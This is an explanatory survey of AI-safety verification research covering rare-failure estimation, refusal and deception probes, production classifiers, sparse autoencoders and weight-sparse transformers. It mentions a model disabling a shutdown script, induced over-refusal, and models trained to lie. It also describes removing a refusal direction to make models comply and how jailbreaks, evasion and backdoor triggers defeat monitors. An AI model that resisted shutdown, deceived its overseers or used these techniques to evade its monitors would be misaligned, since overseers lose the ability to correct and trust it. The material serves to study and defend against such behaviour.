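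The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated how often a value in a network would exceed 3, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. For probabilities near 2 in a million, its typical error was under 30 percent, while sampling with the same amount of computation would do worse than always guessing zero.

Developers could in principle train a network to lower such an estimate, and so reduce a dangerous behavior that never occurred during training. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another one this way, though the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

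### A trained model with 432 parameters

Training introduces structure that these methods don't capture. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models for testing how well researchers can handle that structure. One family of models takes a list of numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second largest.

The smallest model has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its output has six linear pieces, and by checking each one, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The total surprise was about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the amount of selection during training, so ARC considers the model fully understood. For a model with 32 parameters and three input numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of pieces and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

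The next model has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The number of linear pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking each one is no longer practical. ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do. For example, one holds approximately the largest number seen before the latest one. Using this idea, ARC built a different model by hand that is 99 percent accurate. But it can't estimate the trained model's accuracy well from what it knows, because the other 11 units are harder to separate and the approximation errors add up.

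Running this model on a sample of 10,000 random lists gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has posed an open challenge to match this by calculation, and says that success would be a major breakthrough.

### The 2026 estimation contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on ARC's results for random networks. The contest allows any method, including sampling, but ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely.

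In the first main round, the networks had 32 layers of 256 units, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Some of these methods spread the inputs as evenly as possible instead of drawing them at random.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, attributes the problem to the network's depth. In one team's tests, ARC's method with third-order cumulants was 46 times as efficient as sampling at 4 layers, but only 1.3 times at 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the calculated averages accumulate from layer to layer. Calculation still helped with sampling. One team calculated the averages in the sixth layer and used them to correct for chance differences in its sample, which improved the result by a factor of 2.4.

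Calculation competes better with sampling when layers are wider. The contestant jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that sampling overtakes calculation at about 24 layers when each layer has 64 units, but only beyond 48 layers when each has 1,024. For the second round, which closed on October 17, the organizers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make calculation more competitive.

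### Objections and replies

A heuristic estimate has no guaranteed error bound. In the example with three conditions, the estimate of 10^-18 depends entirely on their independence. If all three always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. To address this, ARC proposes building the explanation alongside training, so that it can include any connection that training creates. Even then, the principle covers only average accuracy over the randomness of training and the choice of context, so it doesn't certify a particular network.

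Another objection is that success with random networks may not carry over to trained ones. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and the next step would be to update the explanation after each small change to the weights. ARC acknowledges that this will be much harder, and the 432-parameter model suggests it is still far off. In trained networks, specific higher cumulants can matter a great deal, and the explanation would have to show which ones to track.

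The method also needs formal definitions of the inputs and of failure, a difficulty it shares with proofs about refusal. Wu and Hilton suggest using other models as definitions. For example, one language model could generate requests about chemical weapons, and another could judge the replies. But a capable model might learn to fool the judge. ARC hopes to catch this by explaining why the judge normally approves replies and flagging any it approves for a different reason.

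Attackers don't choose prompts at random. To account for this, Wu and Hilton propose a distribution wide enough to give every possible prompt a nonzero probability. If the model's answers are deterministic and its total failure probability is lower than the probability of the least likely prompt, then no prompt can cause a failure. If all 20-token prompts in GPT-2's vocabulary were equally likely, the failure probability would have to be below 10^-94 to rule out failures this way. An estimate that small would be strong evidence if the method were reliable, but it would be a guarantee only with a proven limit on its error.

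## Probing a model's activations for one behavior

A probe uses a model's activations to score each input as it arrives for one property, such as whether a prompt is harmful. This gives information about individual requests, which an estimate of how often the model fails doesn't provide. Nobody has to know how the model computes the property. A probe also adds very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

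### Building a linear probe

The simplest kind is a linear probe:

1. Collect prompts with and without the property, and label them.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer. This gives a list of numbers x for each token.
3. Find a weight for each activation, and a bias b, so that the score w·x + b is high for prompts with the property and low for the others. The usual method is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights to fit the labels.
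4. Choose a threshold, and flag any prompt that scores above it.
5. Test the probe on new prompts. Report the false alarms (the share of harmless prompts flagged) and the misses (the share of harmful prompts not flagged).

A shortcut for the third step is to set the probe's weights by subtracting the average activations of the harmless prompts from those of the harmful ones. Suppose a layer has two activations, which average (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The weights are then (3, 0), so the second activation doesn't affect the score. The harmful average scores 12 and the harmless average scores 3, so a threshold halfway between them is 7.5. A new prompt with activations (3, 5) scores 9, so the probe flags it. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a prompt lies along it.

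The threshold matters a lot when almost all requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90 percent of attacks and flags 1 percent of harmless requests. In a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when choosing thresholds for Google DeepMind's probes.

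Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. The AUROC can be high even for a probe that misses most cases at any practical threshold. Suppose 2 percent of harmless prompts score higher than every harmful prompt, and the rest score lower than every harmful prompt. The AUROC is then 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but any threshold that flags fewer than 2 percent of harmless prompts misses every harmful one.

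### Reading information and changing behavior

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, at least for the tested data, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction, run the rest of the model, and check whether its behavior changes.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe on 256 examples to predict refusals, and it was over 95 percent accurate on held-out data. In several models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose while the model reasoned about a harmful request and stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer. Then it dropped sharply, and the model complied. Anyone who had checked the probe only during the reasoning would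 have predicted a refusal.

Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention heads. Switching some of them off reduced the rate of harmful replies to under 10 percent, which is evidence that these heads affect the behavior. But the probe may have learned to detect harmful requests instead of upcoming refusals, because its examples of refusal all came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. That would also explain the high scores during the reasoning, though not the drop at the end.

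### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal might have a very simple mechanism. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they separately averaged the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other to get a candidate direction. They did this at every layer for each token after the instruction, and used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the direction with the strongest effect on refusal.

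The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but they refused far fewer when the researchers removed this direction from the activations. Adding the direction made the models refuse 100 harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

If this account were complete, it would simplify a claim such as "this model refuses in domain D", because the condition P on the model's reply could become a condition on one internal number, the position along the refusal direction. Someone would still have to show that every prompt in D makes that number large enough, which tests on 100 prompts can't do. Arditi and colleagues selected the direction for its effect on refusal, so their experiments showed that it can control refusal, but not that it is the only direction that can.

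### Several directions and no unique circuit

*Minionese* (2026) summarizes two later studies, both from 2025, that found more structure. Wollschläger and others found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and others found separate directions for recognizing harm and for refusing, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. A probe for harmfulness would then give a high score to a request that the model is about to answer.

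In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of tasks the model can't perform. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the model they examined most closely, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

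Adding any of these directions had almost the same effect. At the strength reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92 percent of harmful prompts, but also at least 93 percent of harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Some directions led to moral objections, for example, and others to replies that the question was unclear.

Removing directions gave different results. The table shows what share of refusals to harmful prompts turned into other replies when the researchers removed one direction.

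| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective direction from a single category | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single one, so these results support a weaker version of the 2024 claim, in which different refusals share a large common component. The paper also reports that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals but left 30 to 50 percent of the other kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the first row of the table. Either way, a direction measured on general harmful prompts may not account for refusals in domain D, so a claim about D needs to be tested on prompts from D.

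Studies of the weights also found no single place where refusal happens. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied some of the weights from a model with safety training into a matching model without it. On prompts that only the first model had refused, copying the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, restored 17 to 27 of 30 refusals for one pair of models, depending on the benchmark. Copying the attention weights restored 2 to 10. The feed-forward weights also carried over a flaw, making the second model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

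When Zong and colleagues copied feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful first choice in all six searches. But in five of the six, adding more blocks could reduce refusals. The best order also varied between benchmarks. Checking components separately and adding up their effects therefore can't establish a claim about refusal. A component that matters for one set of prompts may also matter less in domain D.

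In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched for refusal circuits in three models that had not yet had safety training and refused only some harmful requests. Each circuit contained less than 1 percent of the parameters. Removing the circuit reduced refusals to below 1 percent, while removing the same number of random components had much less effect. When they switched off everything in the feed-forward layers outside the circuit, the model refused 100 percent of harmful questions from a new collection. However, a circuit that refused every question would get the same score.

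The circuits also weren't unique. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, the circuits shared only 26 percent of their components on average. During safety training, the overlap between circuits from successive versions of the model fell from 98 to 78 percent. A proof about one circuit wouldn't show what the other circuits do, and it might not apply to the next version of the model.

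### Refusal scores as a screening tool

A refusal direction can still help compare versions of a model. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, took the direction from an official release and measured how strongly harmful prompts activated it in modified versions. They converted the result to a score from 0 to 100, using other versions whose behavior they had already tested. On 18 new versions from three model families, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests the models did not comply with. Scoring five versions, including setup, was 3 to 80 times faster than generating and judging their replies, if the behavioral results needed for setup already existed.

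Some individual results were misleading. One "uncensored" version of Llama still activated the refusal direction on harmful prompts but complied with 93.9 percent of harmful requests. A version of Gemma activated it less than the official release did, yet complied with only 7.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 23.0 percent for the official release. That official release still scores about 98, because the score is constructed to give every official release about that value. Huang and colleagues therefore warn against reading the score as a probability of safety, and recommend using it to decide which versions to test first.

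### Deception probes

Deception is harder to probe for than refusal because the correct labels are uncertain. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven existing families of models trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

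They therefore trained 13 new models with hidden beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning. One treats the user as female, for example by choosing feminine forms in a French translation, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes on these models. One, based on earlier work, averages its score over the words of the reply. The other uses the activations at the model's yes or no answer to a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?" The table gives the median balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed.

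| Method | Lies told on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the follow-up answer | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. But it had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had kept only answers where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Part of the first probe's decline comes from its threshold. Its AUROC on the trained models was still 0.75, so its scores contained some information, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations was wrong for these models. The 2025 paper that introduced this type of probe reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies with 1 percent false alarms, but Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the paper's code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2 percent.

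A deception probe may also detect something that tends to accompany deception instead of deception itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes earlier tests in which such probes often flagged fiction and role-play. The probes may have been separating creative from factual writing, which would have worked well on their training examples.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for lie detectors. The "weak hope" is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, even if it only detects something correlated with lying. The "strong hope" is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95 percent chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope far beyond current methods.

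### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

Companies already use probes to screen requests. Kramár and colleagues built probes that use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as language models used to screen the same prompts.

The researchers trained these probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on several other kinds of input. All figures are percentages.

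| Input | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |

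The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. On its own, the request averages 5. With 100,000 tokens of code added, the average falls to about −0.99. The selected probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average, which would still be 5.

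Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by accident. One design that used the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82 percent of the harmless ones. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it was 22 times as expensive.

The best results came from having a probe classify the clear cases and pass the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash checking about 8 percent of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

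### Anthropic's second-generation classifiers

Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used separate language models as filters, which increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The second version, from January 2026, uses a linear probe to check every exchange as the model writes its reply. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate small language model also classifies the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

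Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. The paper compares this refusal rate with the 0.38 percent reported for the first generation, but when Anthropic reran the older design, it refused only 0.073 percent, so the new design accounts for little of that difference.

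A low refusal rate shows that the system rarely blocks ordinary users, but not how many harmful requests got through, since nobody knows how many there were. To test how well the system stops harmful requests, Anthropic had testers spend an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability and no method that answered all eight questions in enough detail. This is the lowest rate of vulnerabilities for any version, but at the previous version's rate, the testers would have found only one or two.

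Of the systems in use, this one comes closest to the second running example, refusal in one domain. The evidence supports the claim that skilled people found it very hard to get the forbidden answers, but not that every request in the domain leads to a refusal.

### Why accuracy is not a guarantee

A linear probe, like the output layer of a guardrail classifier, is easy to bound over a box of activations, but the bound doesn't show which prompts produce those activations. Probing avoids this problem because its results apply only to prompts that have been tested.

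Test results can't fill this gap. The simple Gemini probe caught 86 percent of short attacks but fewer than 1 percent of those in long prompts, and testing it only on short attacks would not have revealed this weakness. The researchers found it because they thought to test long prompts, and there may be other kinds of input that nobody has thought of. Probes also remain vulnerable to deliberate evasion.

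The labels are the other weak point, because they can fit more than one property. If the model refused every harmful prompt in the training data and answered every harmless one, more data of the same kind could not show whether the probe detects harm or refusal. The difference matters most when a model complies with a harmful request, since harm is then present without refusal. Testing the probe on such cases can show which of the two it detects, but these tests only cover correlates that someone has thought to separate.

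### The case for imperfect evidence

Supporters of probes accept these limits. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-authored the 2024 refusal paper and the Gemini paper, told 80,000 Hours that no method can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He compared this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He recommends combining several methods that each add some confidence, and he values probes because they are simple and use little enough compute to run on every request.

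When the interviewer mentioned an experiment in which probes had detected harmful prompts 99.9 percent of the time, Nanda said people would probably be more impressed than they should be, because the probes had not yet faced many people trying to defeat them.

This kind of evidence is arguably better than a proof of the wrong property. A proof that GPT-2's next token stays the same under tiny changes to its embeddings covers only one prompt. A probe that misses 9 percent of short attacks has no guarantee, but it checks every request people send, including those about weapons. A company can also manage the consequences of the probe's errors. If a monitor misses 3 percent of attacks and the misses are independent, someone who sends 30 different attacks has a 60 percent chance of getting at least one through, but will also set off about 29 alarms, which is reason enough to suspend the account.

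Combining monitors helps most when they fail on different inputs. If two monitors each miss 10 percent of attacks independently, both miss only 1 percent, but if they always miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Anthropic found that on jailbreak attempts, scores from its probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than scores from two separate classifiers. Combining a probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers.

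Even so, the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. In those experiments, the probe learned from another classifier's scores on the training examples, and all the classifiers used the same kind of training data. A type of request missing from that data could get past all of them.

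## Safety by listing every feature of a model

Anyone who builds a probe, a filter or a specification has to decide in advance which danger to look for. Some researchers have hoped for a guarantee that doesn't depend on that choice. They would list every feature of a model (every unit of meaning inside it) and check that none produces deception or any other unwanted behavior. This would require understanding the whole model, which narrow certification tries to avoid.

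### Superposition

The obvious way to list a network's features is to find out what activates each of its units. This works for some units in image classifiers, such as those that respond only to a dog's snout or a curve facing left. Such units seem to be rare in large language models, where many units respond to several unrelated things.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explained this with *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, share a single activation h = x1 − x2. The network can read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the readings are 1 and 0, which is correct. If both are 1, h is 0 and the network misses both. But if the features occur independently, each in 1 percent of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000.

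Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store and recover features. The networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions when the features occurred often, but stored more, in overlapping directions, when the features were rare. Language models probably have many rare features, since they can recall facts about people who come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

Superposition may also make invariance harder to achieve. If many features overlap with a given feature, an attacker can change that feature's reading by adding a little of each of the others. As superposition formed in the small networks, they became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks.

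### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover feature directions from a model's activations. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. A sparse one can use more numbers than the input has, as *Position* (2025) explains, but only a few of them can be nonzero at a time. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one layer.
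2. Compute a long list of numbers, called latents, as z = σ(W₁(x − b) + c). The function σ sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest.
3. Reconstruct the activations as x̂ = W₂z + b. Each latent contributes its own direction, a column of W₂, multiplied by the latent's value.
4. Adjust the weights and biases to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Some versions also add a penalty for active latents.
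5. For each latent, collect the texts that activate it most and describe what they have in common.

Researchers call the resulting set of directions a dictionary. Each latent is a candidate for a feature of the model.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have found with these dictionaries. Templeton and others trained dictionaries with up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to deception, power-seeking or dangerous content, and setting them to high values changed the model's output accordingly. But these were selected successes, and the researchers expected a complete list to be orders of magnitude longer.

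### The argument from a complete list

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the goal as being able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Such a worst-case claim has to hold even for inputs unlike any in training. A complete set of features might give researchers something finite to check. This idea, which Olah calls vague and highly speculative, has become known as *enumerative safety*.

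The idea is attractive because nobody has to describe the set of inputs X. A claim about refusal could cover every possible prompt, including kinds that nobody has thought of. The argument needs four premises:

1. Features account for everything the model does.
2. The list contains every feature.
3. Someone can judge whether each feature is harmful.
4. Harmful behavior requires a harmful feature.

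If all four hold and the list contains nothing harmful, the model cannot behave harmfully.

Elhage and colleagues point out that a model needs to represent deception to understand the world, just as it needs to represent nerve agents to refuse requests about them. They therefore suggest checking that the deception features play no part in certain circuits, rather than checking that the model has no such features. This requires a list of the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

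### The strong feature hypothesis

The claim that features account for everything a model does is often called the strong feature hypothesis. In its usual form, each feature is a direction in the activations with a meaning that a person can understand on its own. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites Lewis Smith's argument that the evidence supports only a weaker version, in which some features are directions.

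A chess program shows how the strong version could be false. The program may choose a move because a search through millions of continuations favored it. It stores the move, but nothing in it represents why the move is good. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, without representing that goal anywhere. A model might similarly mislead people through many small habits, without having a feature for deception.

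Other features may have meaning only within a calculation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and someone who looks only at which inputs make the counter equal 7 may find no pattern. Describing latents by the texts that activate them assumes that features aren't like this.

Elhage and colleagues expect networks to represent features as directions because most of their computation is linear. Linear functions can easily read and write directions, and other formats are probably inefficient. This suggests that directions are common, but not that each one has a simple meaning. Supporters can reply that the critique doesn't affect searches for particular features. If researchers find a feature for a hidden goal, they have learned something important even if the model also works in other ways. The strong hypothesis matters when they find no such feature and want to conclude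 that none exists.

### How much the list leaves out

Several measurements show that current dictionaries are incomplete. Shi and colleagues collected the following results, which can't be compared with each other because they measure different things.

| Model | Measure | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variance of activations | up to 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variance of activations, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | 18.6% |
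| A model with 18 layers | Influence along paths from input to output | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts without a satisfying explanation | about 75% |

The Gemma figure comes from a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries of different sizes. For a dictionary with n latents, the unexplained share is

0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

This gives 31 percent for 16,000 latents, 22 percent for a million and 19 percent for a billion. The constant is an extrapolation, and a better method might reduce it. But if the curve holds, making this kind of list longer will never make it complete.

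Engels and colleagues found that large dictionaries mostly fail on the same text as small ones. They split the reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a remainder. In the middle layers, the remainder stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, and new autoencoders trained on it produced latents that were harder to interpret. When they put the reconstructed activations back into the model, both parts of the error made its predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size, so what the dictionaries miss does affect the model's behavior.

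A dictionary can score well overall and still leave large gaps. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction accounts for about 99.9 percent of the variance. The dictionaries reproduced this direction almost perfectly and so explained 99.96 percent of the total variance, but they left 33 percent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

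A small share of the variance can also have a large effect on a model's answers. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two parts. The smaller part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance and consisted of directions that make particular words more likely. Swapping it with the corresponding part of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the larger part did so in only 5 percent.

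Researchers can directly measure how complete a list of features is when they know the true features. Korznikov and others generated artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, some much more frequent than others. Two kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. Other designs recovered more, up to 43 percent.

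This is a serious problem for safety because a dangerous feature may be rare. A dictionary trained on text without a backdoor's trigger would not contain a feature that is active only when the trigger appears.

### Features that split and disappear

A longer list may also divide the same features more finely. Suppose a model represents the language and the topic of a request separately, with 10 languages and 20 topics. Thirty features are enough, but a large dictionary could give each of the 200 combinations its own latent. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for every training example would reconstruct all of them without explaining anything about the model.

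Autoencoders can split a feature into several latents even when the data has no finer structure. Makelov and others generated data from two clusters and found that a random dictionary with 1,000 latents scored better on reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary with two latents. So the new latents in a larger dictionary don't necessarily correspond to new features.

*Absorption* is more dangerous because it makes a latent inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose one latent's direction means "starts with S" and another's means "is the word *short*". If the penalty is the sum of the latents' values, representing *short* with both latents, each at a value of 1, gives a penalty of 2. If the second latent's direction already includes "starts with S", that latent alone reconstructs *short* equally well with a penalty of 1, so the first latent stays inactive on this word.

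Chanin and others found feature absorption in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well but did not activate on *short*, where a separate latent supplied the information that the word starts with S. In their first-letter spelling tests, average absorption rates reached about 35 percent. Similarly, a latent labeled "chemical weapons" could respond to most chemical agents but miss one that has its own latent.

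Retraining the autoencoder also changes the list. Delisle and Tan trained several dictionaries for GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting values. Of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model most, an average of 47 had no close match in another dictionary. Most of these mismatches arose because latents can combine in many ways to form the single dominant direction. Removing that direction before training, then adding it back, raised the share of top latents with a match to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44 to 68 percent of latents had a match.

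Some of this instability may be harmless. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and others in which the unstable latents had weak effects and together covered much the same space in each run. These latents therefore captured much the same information each time but divided it differently. That is good for reconstruction, but judging latents one at a time still requires the right division.

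### Judging millions of features

Reading through 33.5 million latents at one minute each would take about 280 years of full-time work. Olah hopes that features form families, such as "token X in language Y", so that people could understand them as they would a well-organized database. Language models could also judge the latents, but then the safety of one AI system would depend on trusting another.

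Descriptions of features can be convincing even when they mean nothing. Bolukbasi and others asked people to look for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in BERT. People found patterns for 80 percent of individual activations and 82 percent of random directions, but for only 14 percent of random sets of sentences. Automated scoring has a similar weakness. On a test of how well descriptions predict activity, autoencoders with some of their weights frozen at random values scored 0.87, while normally trained ones scored 0.90.

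Tests that change a model's behavior are more informative. When GPT-2 small had to identify the right name in a sentence, edits using a trained dictionary worked much better than edits using a random one. But this kind of test confirms what a latent does on only one task, and a complete list would need such evidence for every latent on every kind of input.

### Harm from harmless features

Judging each feature correctly might not be enough, because features that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination. Instructions for a chemical weapon, for example, may use the same features as ordinary chemistry, such as temperatures, solvents and the order of steps. A list of 33.5 million latents has about 560 trillion pairs, and a harmful combination may need more than two latents.

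Superposition also makes the connections between features hard to interpret. In the example with h = x1 − x2, a later unit that uses h to detect x1 also receives −x2, although the model may not need that connection. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such accidental connections interference weights and describes them as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to claims about the model in general.

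A model can also cause harm because it is confused. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and it always complied once they made clear that shutdown came first. The behavior looked like self-preservation, but a search for a self-preservation feature would have missed its cause.

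### Weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train models that are easier to understand. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections.

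The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything outside it at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

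The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In an early layer, one unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second unit to the end of the string.
3. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes.

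Gao and colleagues tested whether their circuits were sufficient and necessary. The circuits still did their tasks when the researchers froze every other node at its average value. Removing only the circuits' few nodes made performance drop sharply. Like any test on sample prompts, these tests can miss a rare prompt on which another part of the network interferes.

Understanding a circuit can also reveal where the behavior fails. In the circuit that decides whether to close one bracket or two, an attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Long lists also caused this failure in ordinary models of similar ability.

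Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a frontier model. Instead, they suggest training a sparse model to match an existing one on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving refusal or deception. In a first experiment, they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and translated the change into a matched ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write the other type.

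A circuit explains what its components do on only one task. The main components of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a 2026 paper, tests whether single weights have a meaning across all the training data. A language model writes a short account of when a weight matters, and the method checks this account on new data. The accounts passed this check for 17 to 35 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 percent in two ordinary ones. This is progress, but about two thirds of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model still have no verified account.

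### Full understanding or concrete tasks

Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI paper, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Two explanations of a model can predict the same behavior. For example, a model might behave the same way whether it shares its developers' goals or only pretends to. Looking at the mechanism could show which explanation is right. It could also show why a safety method works, and therefore whether the method will keep working on future systems very different from current ones.

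Gao also argues that the field can measure its progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while the new method's circuits for behaviors of roughly similar complexity use about half a dozen channels and units. The comparison is imperfect because the new circuits come from models trained to be understandable. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt. Researchers might use a fully understood model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, to learn how to build a larger one.

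A commenter on Gao's essay objected that no person could keep every detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model, and this requirement also makes compact proofs so hard. The commenter wrote that if researchers settle for a less certain answer, it is unclear what makes their approach more ambitious than the alternatives.

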